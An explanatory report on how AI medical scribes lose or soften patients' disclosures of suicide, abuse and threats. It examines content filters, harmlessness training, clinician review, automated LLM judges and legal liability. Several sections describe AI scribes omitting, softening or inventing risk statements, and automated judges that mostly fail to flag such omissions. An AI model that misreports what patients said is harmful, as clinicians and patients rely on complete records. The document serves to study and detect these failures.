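When Azure's filter blocks a request, Microsoft sends the scribe's software an error that names the category responsible. What the clinician sees depends on how the scribe company handles that error. If the product sends the whole transcript at once, the clinician gets no note and will notice. If it drafts each section separately, a blocked section could be missing from a note that otherwise looks normal. None of the forum posts describes this happening, but it would be an easy mistake for a developer to make.

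Müller's post suggests that the filter might cause silent loss more directly, by deleting phrases from a note. Müller makes the same complaint twice in the post, writing once that the filter "blocks" the clinical phrases and once that it "blocks or redacts" them. A filter that deleted "past suicidal ideation" and let the rest of the note through would be far more dangerous than one that produced an error. But Microsoft's documentation describes blocking a whole request or response and doesn't mention deleting phrases, so "redacts" may just be loose wording.

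A filter is more likely to cause silent omissions indirectly, when people remove sensitive text to avoid a block. In one reply to Müller, Microsoft suggested that clinicians review the raw transcript and that only "redacted or clinician-approved sections" be sent to the model. *Azure OpenAI API* (Bell, 2026) describes a start-up that redacted anything in a blocked prompt that the filter might have misread, but the filter still blocked it. If a scribe company removed patients' words about suicide in the same way, the model would write a fluent note from an incomplete transcript. The filter would report no error, and the clinician would have no sign that anything was missing.

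Unlike a simple block, harmlessness training would affect a model's wording, so it could explain the softening. But models also soften text for reasons unrelated to safety.

The nearest controlled evidence of downplaying is the 2025 LSE experiment in which Gemma played down women's problems. Sam Rickman took real social care records, changed only the gender of the person described, and had several models summarize both versions. The change of gender must therefore have caused the difference in Gemma's wording. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference.

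This shows that a model can make a care summary milder without anyone asking it to. It doesn't show that harmlessness training is the cause, because Rickman varied the person's gender, not the model's training. A model trained to avoid distressing subjects should soften them for men as well as women, so a gap between the two more probably comes from how people write about men and women in the training text. Two models from 2019, before developers routinely used this kind of safety training, also showed some differences by gender.

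Some documented errors suggest a cause other than safety training. No developer trains a model to be cautious about weight gain, yet a scribe in Fox and colleagues' census softened an urgent warning about it. A model trained to avoid discussing methods would be expected to leave out overdose as the method, as the Berlin report did. But that report also left out that the patient had credibly distanced herself from acting on her thoughts. Training for caution would not explain the second omission, whereas ordinary compression explains both.

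Therapists also report that AI notes invent risk, which models should seldom do if training has made them generally reluctant to write about suicide and abuse. According to ClearHealthCosts (2025), therapists have found suicidal thoughts and sexual abuse in AI-written notes when nobody had mentioned them in the session. One therapist wrote on a forum for therapists who use Alma, an online therapy platform, that its note tool had recorded childhood sexual abuse that the client never experienced. These are anecdotes, and a model could invent risk in one note and soften it in another. But they make a general aversion unlikely, as does Castro and colleagues' finding that notes written with AI scribes described more psychiatric symptoms than other notes.

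Harmlessness training might still have a narrower effect. A model might record "suicidal thoughts" but be less likely to record the method, the place or the number of tablets, since these details most resemble the content it has learned to avoid. Its note would then score well on risk recall but convey a less severe risk than the patient described. Most audits so far would have missed this, because they count errors without grading how severe a risk the note conveys.

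### Products with clinical settings

A scribe company can do a lot to prevent filter errors. Microsoft's *Transparency whitepaper* explains how Dragon Copilot, the company's AI scribe, handles sensitive text. Before text goes to the language model, the product checks it against a list of words and phrases associated with harm, including self-harm and violence, and scores it with a classifier. An allow list then lets through flagged words that clinical work requires. The product repeats these checks on the model's response. Microsoft says it aims to minimize accidental blocking of clinically necessary terms.

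This is a sensible design, though it would probably work better for clinicians' vocabulary than for patients'. A company can add "suicidal ideation" to an allow list, but it can't list every way a patient might describe wanting to die. The allow list applies to flagged words, and Microsoft doesn't explain whether it also overrides the classifier's score for a whole passage. Microsoft also doesn't publish how often the remaining checks block a clinical note. In the whitepaper, it acknowledges that summaries can omit findings but doesn't attribute this to the filters.

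Under Microsoft's policy as of June 2026, companies that build scribes on Azure can adjust the filters' severity thresholds themselves but need Microsoft's approval to turn a filter partly or fully off. Only customers and partners with a Microsoft account team, or in an eligible program, can apply. According to the staff reply to Müller, Microsoft generally looks for a signed agreement covering patient data, verified clinician logins, audit logs, documented patient consent and secure storage.

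Small companies may be unable to get an exception. Microsoft's *Configure content filters* stated in December 2025 that it was not then possible to become a managed customer. Bell's start-up, which handles sensitive data, applied for an exception in spring 2026. Microsoft refused, giving the reason as "Unmanaged", and said it was not accepting applications for managed status. A large supplier of hospital software is much more likely to have an account team at Microsoft. Filter errors are therefore most likely to persist in products from small companies, including new ones that specialise in mental health.

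Microsoft's documentation could also lead a developer to choose the wrong setting. A threshold of "low" is the strictest option because it blocks everything graded low or above. The configuration guide describes this correctly, but the page on severity levels calls it the "least restrictive setting". A developer who relied on that page could select the strictest filter while trying to loosen the filtering. B.B reported having set the thresholds to "the lowest available level", which could mean either the strictest setting or the least strict.

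Products built for clinicians can still refuse requests. The company behind BastionGPT, an AI tool for medical documentation and therapy notes, says the tool is tuned for health care and that most legitimate clinical documentation goes through. This implies that some doesn't, but the company gives no figure.

No approval process exists for harmlessness training, but a scribe company can choose another model, train an open one further, or write better instructions. Kim and colleagues warn that weakening safeguards carries serious risks in mental health, and they prefer adding checks designed for the field. They are mainly concerned with chatbots that act as therapists. A scribe that writes only for a clinician poses much less danger to the patient when it repeats a suicide plan in full, which is a good reason to treat the two differently.

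Clinical products, including most of the scribes that Ontario approved, still lose mental health details. The auditor's report doesn't identify which models or filters the scribes used, so readers can't tell from it whether safety measures contributed to the loss.

### Other explanations and what each predicts

Several more ordinary causes could produce the same gaps in a note. Each would leave different evidence, which a researcher could look for by comparing the audio, the transcript and the draft.

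| Possible cause | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Content filter | An error in the software's log, with a note or section missing |
| Harmlessness training | A correct transcript, with risk statements lost more often than equally important facts expressed in a similar way |
| Inability to recognise risk | The model also misses the risk when asked directly whether the text contains any |
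| Limit on length | Brief remarks on any subject lost, and fewer losses in longer notes |
| Template with no heading for risk | Far fewer losses once somebody adds the heading |
| Speech recognition error | A transcript that is already wrong |
| Indirect language | Hints lost and plain statements kept, whatever the subject |
| Instructions to be empathetic | Milder wording for all bad news, including physical illness |

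The easiest explanation to test is that models can't recognize self-harm in notes, and this looks unlikely when clinicians have already written it down. In *Detection of Self-Harm in Electronic Mental Health Records*, Kormilitzin, Joyce and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma 3, an open Google model, on real psychiatric notes from Oxford Health, an NHS trust, using a secure system within the trust. Two experts had labelled 1,352 notes for acts of self-harm, and the researchers held back 268 of them for the final test. The model identified about 92% of the notes that described self-harm and correctly classified 97% of the notes that didn't.

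Gemma 3, a later model in the same family as the one that played down women's needs in Rickman's experiment, can evidently recognise self-harm in a note when asked. If a similar model leaves self-harm out of a summary, the more likely reason is how it selects and words information. The Oxford result also shows that harmlessness training didn't stop the model from processing explicit accounts of self-harm.

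The study has limits as evidence about scribes. It covered acts of self-harm and excluded suicidal thoughts, which make up much of what patients disclose in a consultation. The researchers refined their instructions on hundreds of labelled notes, which few scribe companies are likely to have done for self-harm. They also used clinicians' written notes, which tend to be more direct than patients' speech.

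The model was much worse at dating self-harm. It identified only 75% of the notes describing self-harm in the previous 90 days, and 53% of those describing older episodes. The second figure is very uncertain because the test contained few such notes. The University of Oxford's *Self-harm hidden in clinical notes* calls timing the hardest technical challenge of the project. The two experts agreed less often about timing than about whether self-harm had occurred. A summarizer could therefore record a recent overdose as an old one, and make the patient look safer, without any influence from safety training.

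Length limits and templates are likely causes when a risk statement is brief and unrelated to the reason for the appointment. The man with back pain talked about his suicidal thoughts for a minute or two in a consultation about his spine. If the software also dropped his brief mention of a penicillin allergy, the obvious explanation would be that both mentions were short. If it kept the allergy but dropped the overdose, the template might still be responsible, since most templates have a place for allergies. Templates can also omit facts that aren't sensitive, such as the diagnoses missing from one scribe's notes in Fox and colleagues' census.

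Patients' indirect language probably explains a good share of the losses too. Nelson and colleagues' crisis messages include one that calls self-harm scars "relief lines" and another from a person who is scared and feels they are "always walking on eggshells when he's around". A scribe might reasonably record the second as stress at home. Blaming harmlessness training would require showing that the model also loses disclosures as plain as "he hit me". Indirect language also makes differential omission harder to interpret. Patients usually mention something like a knee injury directly, so a scribe that handles hints badly will lose risk statements more often than other facts, and its ratio will be well above 1 even if safety training has no effect.

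Instructions in the prompt, such as the request for empathetic language in the German study of notes rewritten for patients, can also soften a note. A model that follows such a prompt will make a plan for suicide sound gentler, and it will probably do the same to a diagnosis of advanced cancer. A company that sells patient-friendly summaries could easily check this by running the same notes with and without the request for empathy.

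## Whether clinicians and automated checks catch a missing risk statement

When people worry about lost information, suppliers and health services usually say that a clinician checks and signs every note. That check protects the man with back pain only if his GP notices that a tidy note about his spine doesn't mention the tablets. Researchers don't appear to have tested whether clinicians notice missing risk statements, but they have measured how often clinicians catch other errors in AI drafts.

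### What clinicians catch

The closest test is *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025) by Biro and colleagues, who also audited two commercial scribes. They gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply to edit. Four drafts contained errors. The physicians missed two-thirds of these on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. At least 13 of the 20 missed each faulty draft, and only one physician corrected all four. Even so, 90% rated the drafts as trustworthy. Fox and colleagues report that the physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each.

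A GP using a scribe might catch more errors than Biro's physicians did, because she was in the room and can compare the draft with her memory. She might also catch fewer, because a note is longer than a reply to a message, and Biro's physicians had the patient's own words in front of them.

Clinicians can still miss many omissions when they have the source to hand. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that flags likely errors in medical summaries. In a preliminary study of 75 reviews, clinicians caught 50.4% of omissions without the flags. With the flags, they caught 60.3% themselves, or 79.0% counting everything the tool pointed out to them, and the reviews took no longer.

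Human review works much better on some other errors. *For the record*, a review of AI documentation in dentistry and wider healthcare, cites research in which it cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But a wrongly transcribed word, unlike a missing risk statement, is usually on the page for the reader to question.

### How much clinicians edit, and how soon

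Some clinicians edit AI drafts heavily, while others barely change them. In the 960 drafts for which Taylor and colleagues had editing data, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the drafts unchanged. One physician changed 69% of the words on average, and another changed less than 2%. Physicians may have left a draft unchanged because it needed no edits or because they barely read it.

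Some of this editing adds missing information. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, clinicians edited 248 notes, adding a median of 50 words to drafts with a median length of 168 words and deleting a median of zero. Word counts can't show whether any of the additions restored a disclosure that the draft had omitted.

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, identified 713 edits that 73 clinicians made to 200 notes and coded them by subject. Many edits covered more than one subject. Tests, procedures and orders came up in 40% of the edits, symptoms in 30% and medication in 27%. Social context, the category most likely to include violence at home, came up in 18%. The coding scheme had no category for risk, and only two of the notes came from psychiatry.

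*Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* describes an earlier analysis in which clinicians edited the assessment and plan most heavily. The man's disclosure belongs in the history, which they edited less, so they may be less likely to notice if it is missing.

*For the record* gives a mean of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft in simulations, nearly a third of a fifteen-minute appointment. The emergency department study estimated that reading all 248 drafts would take 3.1 hours, or about 45 seconds each. That estimate is based on an average reading speed, so it shows how long a careful reader would need rather than how long anybody spent.

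Clinicians may also review a draft long after the conversation. In Taylor and colleagues' study, a quarter of the quality assessments started more than 21 hours after the visit. They acknowledge that the delay could have affected what physicians noticed, but they didn't measure the effect. A GP would probably remember a suicide disclosure that evening, but she is more likely to forget a remark about a husband's temper, especially after seeing twenty other patients.

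### Why an omission is hard to notice

A GP can read a false statement in the draft and disagree with it, but if the draft doesn't mention suicide at all, the GP has to remember unprompted that it was discussed and then notice that it is missing.

*Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) suggests that automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over contrary evidence, makes omissions harder to detect than visible mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment that shows how strong this bias can be. In it, 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. But those errors were all visible, so the experiment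 doesn't show that omissions are harder to detect.

The physicians in Biro and colleagues' study caught omissions about as often as the other kind of error, which counts against the idea that people are especially bad at noticing them. But they saw only four faulty drafts, too few to reveal a moderate difference. An unanswered question is also easier to spot when the patient's message is next to the reply.

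Clinicians could spot omissions more easily by checking for particular subjects. Draper and colleagues found that psychosocial context, such as stressors and social history, was among the content that scribes left out most often, and they advise clinicians to check it closely. A GP is much more likely to remember the tablets if she asks herself "Did he say anything about suicide, violence or abuse?" than if she asks "Is this note all right?"

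### Testing LLM judges on missing facts

Few clinics could pay a second clinician to compare every note with its transcript. A cheaper option is an LLM judge, a second language model that compares the two and flags errors. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (August 2026), Fox and colleagues tested whether these judges can find omissions.

To get notes with exactly one known fault, the team had a model list the facts in each consultation's transcript without seeing any note, and had other models audit the list. They used the list to correct and complete a note, then made faulty copies, each with one fact removed or one statement added or altered. This gave 500 pairs of notes, 298 with an omission and 202 with added or altered content.

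Removing a fact completely was hard because about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place in the clinical notes. When the team tried to delete every trace of a fact, 44% of the attempts failed verification, mostly because the fact was still there or the note no longer read naturally.

Fox and colleagues tested eight versions of a simple judge. Some were asked to check only whether the transcript supported the note, and others also whether anything important was missing. Each version gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, either once or eight times. The researchers then calculated how often each version rated the faulty note below the matching complete note, counting ties as half. Random guessing would score 0.5.

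The eight judges scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, but between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. A judge from a second model family showed the same gap.

A real clinic would not have a complete version of the same note for comparison, and without one the judges were of little use. The best of the scoring judges flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of complete notes. One yes/no judge flagged 42.3% of notes with an omission, but also 32.1% of complete notes.

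Rewording the instructions didn't solve the problem. The instructions for an automated judge that Fox and colleagues' company uses commercially included the line "Omissions are NOT errors". Deleting that line reduced the share of omissions the judge caught from 16.4% to 13.1%, while telling it to report clinically significant omissions raised the share to 25.6%. The judge wrongly flagged 12.1% of complete notes under all three wordings. Software that searched for better prompts found none that reliably improved results on new consultations.

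Asking a judge to check for completeness can simply make it more likely to flag any text. Fox and colleagues tested this instruction on a separate set of clinical texts, none of which had anything missing. It raised the share of error-free texts that the judge wrongly flagged from 52.8% to 72.9%.

The likely explanation is that "Is anything missing?" gives the model, like the GP, nothing specific to check.

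The judges in the main test could not reason before answering, so these figures probably understate what current models can do. Letting one of them reason raised its score on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67. Its score on added or altered content also rose, so the gap between the two scores remained.

### Listing the facts and checking each one

Detection improved when Fox and colleagues replaced the open question with many specific ones. Their pipeline uses separate model calls to list the facts in the transcript and look for each one in the note. It builds on the approach Schumacher and colleagues used in 2023 to measure omissions.

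Suppose the man says, "Some nights I think about taking all my tablets at once," and the only related line in the note is "Poor sleep and low mood." The pipeline would work like this:

1. A model reads the transcript, but not the note, and lists about 40 facts with supporting quotations. One of them is "thinks some nights about taking all his tablets at once".
2. A model audits the list, removes duplicates and unsupported facts, and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral. It should grade the overdose thoughts as critical.
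3. A model looks for each fact in the note and marks it as fully present, partly present or absent. "Low mood" doesn't mention an overdose, so this fact should be absent.
4. The software flags the note because a critical fact is absent. The GP sees the missing fact, its grade and the man's words.

Each step can fail. If speech recognition missed the sentence, the list would not contain it. The software would not flag the note if the audit graded the overdose thoughts only as supporting, or if the model decided that "low mood" partly covered them. A softened version such as "occasional thoughts of not wanting to be here" would be even more likely to pass, because the rule flags only absent facts.

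The grades are also open to dispute. Without seeing the pipeline's grades, a physician on the team regraded ten of the facts that had triggered flags. He considered all ten clinically material but only one critical. A clinic could avoid much of this uncertainty by setting the software to treat every risk statement as critical.

Fox and colleagues also tested giving one model a single long prompt to list the facts and check them itself, with room to reason. The model scores the note out of 10, and any score below 10 counts as a flag.

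| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Critical omissions that it flagged | Complete notes that it wrongly flagged | Cost per note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 24.6% | 39.7% | 2.7% | $0.45 |
| Single prompt | 36.9% | 58.9% | 6.2% | $0.046 |

Both the single prompt and the pipeline miss most omissions. The single prompt catches more of them than the pipeline and costs a tenth as much, but it gives the clinician only a number. The pipeline identifies the missing fact, which seems more useful to a busy GP.

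When the researchers gave an ordinary judge the pipeline's list of facts but still asked for one overall score, the judge achieved only about a third of the pipeline's improvement. Averaging the pipeline's answers also worked badly, because one missing fact among nearly 40 hardly changes the average. Complete notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%. A note could therefore score well on completeness while omitting a suicide plan.

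The error rates were much different on real scribe notes. Fox and colleagues ran both methods on 261 notes from their companion census, 87 of which had a verified omission. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of those 87 notes and 22.4% of the notes in which the census had found no error. The single prompt flagged 85.1% of the notes with a verified omission and 44.2% of the others. Some of the apparent false alarms may have been real omissions that the census missed. With a stricter threshold, the single prompt flagged 32.2% of the notes with a verified omission and 5.2% of the others. A clinic would need to set its own threshold using notes from its own scribe.

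Neither method reliably detected a fact that was missing from its proper place but stated elsewhere in the note. The pipeline caught none of the 57 cases, and the single prompt caught four. Suppose the history leaves out the man's overdose thoughts, but the plan says "weekly prescriptions because of thoughts of overdose". A judge that doesn't flag the omission isn't entirely wrong, because a doctor who reads the whole note will learn of the risk. In 55 of the 61 such cases in the full benchmark, the surviving statement was under a different heading. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately, but they haven't tested this.

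### Learning importance from past summaries

The same problem is larger for summarizers, because a patient's record may contain hundreds of sentences, most of which don't belong in a summary. *OmitEHR* uses doctors' past choices to decide which sentences matter. A language model labeled which sentences in the notes from 5,000 hospital admissions were covered by the doctor's own summary, and a smaller model learned to predict those labels. For a new admission, the smaller model picks the 100 sentences a doctor would be most likely to include, and a language model checks whether the AI summary covers them.

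Two clinicians reviewed the ten most important omissions that *OmitEHR* suggested for each of 25 AI summaries. At least one confirmed 141 of the 250 suggestions (56.4%), and both confirmed 71. When a language model judged importance instead, at least one clinician confirmed 83. *OmitEHR* took less than 20 seconds and cost $0.03 to $0.13 per summary.

The method would probably correct individual doctors' lapses. If most doctors mention a recent overdose in their summaries and one forgets, the model should still learn that overdoses matter. But it would also learn the habits that doctors share. If they rarely include a night nurse's note about suicidal thoughts in the summary of an admission for pneumonia, the model would probably rank such sentences below the top 100, and the language model would never check whether the summary included them. The ranking model would also learn to rank abuse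 low from doctors who deliberately leave it out of a summary to protect the patient.

The developers acknowledge that doctors' summaries may leave out important information. Their clinical test couldn't show whether the software missed such information, because the clinicians judged only the omissions it suggested. All the admissions were in internal medicine, where suicide risk is seldom the main concern. Hospitals could reduce the problem by checking that summaries include every risk statement, whatever its predicted importance.

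Bedi and colleagues' tool has a related weakness. It also uses human-written summaries as a guide to what matters, and users can limit the average share of omissions that it leaves unflagged. That limit applies to omissions of all kinds together, so the tool could meet it while missing every disclosure of abuse. The tool also flags so much text that few doctors would read it all. With the limit at 15%, it highlighted an average of 236 source sentences for each discharge summary in one hospital dataset, about two-thirds of the record.

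### How many risk statements might get through

A rough calculation shows how these rates combine:

**Risk statements lost per year** = consultations × share with a risk statement × omission rate × (1 − catch rate)

Every input in this table is an assumption, including that each affected consultation contains one risk statement.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations per year | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |
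| Share with a risk statement | 1% | 3% | 5% |
| Omission rate in drafts | 3% | 10% | 20% |
| Clinicians' catch rate | 80% | One-third | 25% |
| **Risk statements lost** | **600** | **20,000** | **75,000** |

In the middle case, 300,000 consultations contain a risk statement, the drafts omit 30,000 of these statements, and clinicians restore 10,000. Ten million consultations is fewer than Canada's scribe programme would cover in a year at its latest monthly rate. The low and high omission rates roughly match the lowest and highest rates audits have found for facts of all kinds. The catch rates in the middle and high cases come from Biro and colleagues' study. The 80% catch rate in the low case allows for the possibility that clinicians remember a disclosure of suicidal thoughts much better than an ordinary fact. The share of consultations with a risk statement is a guess.

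The high estimate is 125 times the low one, so the calculation can't show how large the problem is. It also doesn't show how many losses are due to AI, since clinicians would have left some of these statements out of their own notes. The total doesn't include softened statements.

An automated check could recover some missing risk statements, but it would also raise false alarms. Suppose the pipeline caught 39.7% of the 20,000 statements that clinicians missed in the middle case, and clinicians acted on every flag. About 12,000 would still be lost. If the pipeline wrongly flagged 2.7% of all notes, clinicians would also have to deal with roughly 270,000 false alarms a year, or 34 for each risk statement recovered. A check that looked only for missing risk statements should raise far fewer false alarms, because most consultations don't contain any risk statements.

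## What a missing risk statement does to patients, and who is liable

Most missing risk statements probably do no harm. Few people who mention suicidal thoughts go on to kill themselves, and the next clinician may ask about those thoughts again. A missing statement becomes dangerous when somebody who wasn't at the visit has to make a decision from the note.

### Decisions that rely on the note

Suppose the man with back pain returns a fortnight later, still in pain and sleeping badly, and sees a different GP. She considers amitriptyline, an antidepressant that doctors often prescribe in low doses for persistent pain. It can be fatal in overdose. If the first GP's note mentions his thoughts about taking all his tablets, she can choose a safer drug or give him a week's supply at a time. If the note mentions only "poor sleep and low mood", she may well prescribe a month's supply.

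Keeping fewer tablets within reach seems to reduce overdose deaths. Keith Hawton and colleagues estimated in 2013 that the UK's 1998 limit on paracetamol pack sizes had cut deaths from paracetamol overdose in England and Wales by 43% over its first 11 years. Their study covered packs sold in shops, but the same reasoning applies to prescriptions.

Hospital staff depend on notes in similar ways. Nurses on a psychiatric ward decide how closely to watch a patient, from hourly checks to staying within arm's length, partly based on what the previous shift recorded. A patient who disclosed suicidal thoughts on Tuesday night may be on hourly checks by Thursday if the handover summary contains only Wednesday's denial. In an emergency department, a triage nurse has a few minutes to decide whether a patient can safely wait alone. Crisis teams work with patients to write safety plans that list warning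 signs, ways of coping, people to call and steps for keeping dangerous items out of reach. If the team didn't know about the man's tablets, his plan could omit its most useful step, which is keeping them out of his reach.

A record of possible abuse may mean little until a second clinician adds to it. A doctor who sees a toddler with a bruised ear will consider abuse more seriously if last month's note records that the mother is afraid of her partner's temper. When a patient threatens someone, the most important detail is often the target's name, because nobody can warn the target if the note says only "a colleague".

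Two English cases, neither involving AI, show what can happen when records play down a risk. In June 2023 Valdo Calocane, who had paranoid schizophrenia, killed three people in Nottingham. The Care Quality Commission, which regulates health and social care in England, reviewed his care in 2024 and found that some of his risk assessments had minimised or omitted key details, including his refusal to take medication. It also found other failures, such as the decision to discharge him to his GP, so better notes alone might not have prevented the killings.

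In the other case, a London hospital admitted seven-year-old Victoria Climbié in July 1999 with suspected deliberate injuries. A consultant decided that the marks were scabies, and a junior doctor wrote to social services that child protection was no longer an issue. Victoria went home with the great-aunt who was abusing her, and died in February 2000. Lord Laming's public inquiry reported in 2003 that nurses at a second hospital had seen signs of abuse that were never recorded in her notes. The first hospital's letter is the closer parallel to an AI summary, because it reduced a complicated set of concerns to one reassuring conclusion.

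When a note omits a risk statement, the next clinician mostly loses practical information about what the patient has thought of doing, whether he has the means, and who could help. A fuller note doesn't make suicide predictable. In its 2022 guidance on self-harm, England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence tells clinicians not to use risk scales to predict suicide, and not to grade patients as low, medium or high risk when deciding who gets treatment.

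### What an invented risk costs

An invented statement can also do serious harm. In California, a false record of suicidal intent could contribute to an involuntary hold of up to 72 hours. In England, the usual order for assessment allows a hospital to detain a patient for up to 28 days. Clinicians have to examine the patient first, so a false line in a note should not be enough by itself. But it could influence how they interpret the patient's answers, and a patient who truthfully denies making the statement may seem to be hiding something.

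Some consequences outlast the crisis. Admission under California's 72-hour hold generally bars a person from owning a gun for five years. An invented disclosure of child abuse in a patient's note could prompt social workers in England to visit the family and interview the children, and the record of their enquiries remains even if they find nothing. Later letters and summaries can repeat a false entry long after everyone has forgotten where it came from, and a patient who reads it may tell doctors less.

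The English social worker whose AI tool invented suicidal ideation noticed the error before it entered the record. Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* quotes the social worker as saying it "could have had implications further on down the road". Another social worker told the same researchers that wrong names and a conversation about somebody's cat had reached a child's file because a colleague hadn't proofread properly.

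Omitting a real disclosure is usually worse than inventing one, because the omission can lead to a death, while a false alarm often ends with a conversation. Software still shouldn't exaggerate risk to be safe, because if staff learn that half the suicide entries in their records are wrong, they will stop acting on the accurate ones too.

### Negligence after a suicide

Malpractice law in the United States varies by state, but a family suing after a suicide generally has to prove that the clinician owed the patient a duty of care, that she fell below the standard of a reasonably careful colleague, and that this caused the death. Courts look at whether she assessed the patient reasonably and responded sensibly to what she knew or should have found out. They don't expect her to predict every suicide.

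The note is often the best evidence of this, because the patient is dead and the clinician's memory has faded. Lawyers' common warning to doctors that "if it wasn't documented, it didn't happen" is not a rule of law. A doctor can testify about a conversation she never wrote down, but a jury may not believe her.

A missing entry can therefore hurt either the GP or the man's family. If the GP asked him about his tablets, discussed his daughter and arranged a follow-up, she loses her best defence when the scribe leaves this out. The same omission would hide her carelessness from his family if she ignored what he told her.

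In England, a court asks whether a responsible body of doctors would have acted as the clinician did, and whether their view is logical. Hospitals can also have a duty under human rights law to protect a patient from a risk they knew or ought to have known about. Melanie Rabone, a voluntary psychiatric patient with a history of suicide attempts, killed herself in 2005 during home leave that her hospital had allowed. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2012 that the NHS trust should have taken reasonable steps to protect her from a "real and immediate" risk of suicide. A trust probably couldn't escape this duty by pointing to a summary that omitted what a patient had told one of its nurses.

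Causation is often the hardest part to prove. If the second GP prescribes a month's supply of amitriptyline and the man takes all of it that night, his family can plausibly argue that a complete note would have saved him. If he dies by another method six months later, they will find it much harder to connect his death to the missing sentence.

### Threats to others and reports of abuse

The best-known duty to protect people other than the patient comes from California. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told his psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could readily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. Campus police detained Poddar briefly and released him. According to her parents' lawsuit, the psychologist's superior then ordered staff to destroy the therapy notes and the letter to the police. Nobody warned Tarasoff,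 and Poddar killed her two months later.

In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who determines, or should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Other jurisdictions have adopted, widened or rejected this duty.

| Jurisdiction | Current position | What a missing entry could conceal |
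|---|---|---|
| California | Psychotherapists must act on a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. A 2004 appeal ruling included threats that a relative passes on. | The victim's identity, or the relative's warning |
| Washington State | A 2016 ruling requires mental health professionals to take reasonable care to protect foreseeable victims, even if the patient has named nobody. | Earlier threats or violence that made the victim foreseeable |
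| Texas | The state's Supreme Court refused in 1999 to create a duty to warn. Professionals may tell the police or medical staff. | The facts they would need to decide whether to do so |
| England | Doctors have no general duty to warn, but may break confidentiality to prevent death or serious harm. | The same facts |

The therapist who heard the threat has to act whether or not the scribe recorded it. The omission is more dangerous when the patient changes therapists. If a new therapist in California reads only "anger towards ex-partner", and the patient doesn't repeat the threat, the new therapist may never learn that somebody needs protection.

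A clinician could also delete information about a threat while editing the note. NHS England tells scribe users to consider whether information about other people belongs in the record, and to remove it if not. This is sensible advice for irrelevant details, but a clinician who applied it carelessly could remove the name of the person the patient had threatened.

Duties to report abuse usually fall on the individual who suspects it. In California, doctors and many other professionals who reasonably suspect child abuse must phone the authorities immediately, or as soon as practicable, and send a written report within 36 hours. Failing to report is a crime. In Ontario, anyone with reasonable grounds to suspect that a child needs protection must report it themselves. In England, health professionals, teachers and social workers must tell the police if a girl under 18 says she has undergone female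 genital milation. Most other child protection referrals there have long been made under professional guidance rather than a criminal duty.

A clinician fulfils these duties by making the report, whether or not the disclosure is in the note. But a busy doctor may rely on her notes at the end of the day to see which calls she needs to make, and if the scribe has left out the disclosure, she could miss the deadline. A doctor who later sees the patient for a second injury may never suspect anything, because the disclosure that would have explained it isn't in the note.

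### When a recording contradicts the note

Suppose the man with back pain dies of an overdose, and the first GP's practice still has the recording. If her note omits what he told her about his thoughts, his family could use the recording to show that she knew about them and that her record was incomplete. The recording might also help her, because it would contain the questions she asked and the follow-up she arranged. Hippo Education's *Medical Malpractice and AI Scribing Apps*, a guide from a medical training company, says a recording can damage the defence if it confirms the patient's account, or protect it if it supports the clinician.

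A recording could be just as important in the other cases. If it includes the name of the person threatened, a therapist in California could hardly argue that the victim was unidentifiable. If a child describes being hit, the recording shows what day the doctor had reason to suspect abuse.

Patients in England can ask for the audio and transcript if the organisation still holds them. NHS England advises organisations to pause deletion when they receive a request, and notes that the law on access to dead patients' records covers a scribe's recordings as well as its notes. But organisations may delete the audio and transcript after the note is signed off, so a family that asks a month after a suicide may find only the signed note.

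A judge in Washington State has taken a narrower view of patients' rights, treating exam-room audio as administrative material, similar to a doctor's handwritten notes. The American Medical Association's *Patients don't have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* describes the decision as one of the first of its kind in the country. The ruling concerned a patient's right to obtain a recording, but in a malpractice suit, a court can usually order the defendant to hand over relevant evidence whether or not the patient could have requested it earlier. Law360's *When AI Listens, Are Patients Entitled To The Recording?* suggests that a patient's fight for the recording of a telehealth visit could signal more litigation.

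Some health organisations will see a legal advantage in deleting recordings quickly. Deleting them on a routine schedule is very different from deleting one after a patient's death, when a lawsuit is foreseeable. An American court may penalise a defendant for deleting a recording at that point.

### Does signing the note make the clinician liable?

A clinician who signs a note is responsible for its accuracy but, contrary to a common assumption, is not automatically liable for what is missing from it. NHS England holds the user "responsible and accountable" for the accuracy of what enters the record. Medical Protection, which defends doctors in legal cases, tells them in its September 2026 statement *AI scribe tools are missing essential non-verbal cues* that they are responsible for ensuring that notes "do not omit potentially relevant information". To award damages, a court would still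 need proof of carelessness and of harm.

The argument also assumes that a careful clinician would have noticed the gap, which is far from certain. Physicians in Biro's study missed about two-thirds of the errors in AI-drafted replies. Notes were incomplete before AI, too. In *Are AI scribes safe?* (Shryock, 2025), the nursing researcher Maxim Topaz says human clinicians never documented about half of the problems that patients raised aloud. The law requires reasonable care rather than perfection, and a defendant could cite figures like these.

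I would not expect that defence to go far for a GP who signed the note five minutes after hearing about an overdose.

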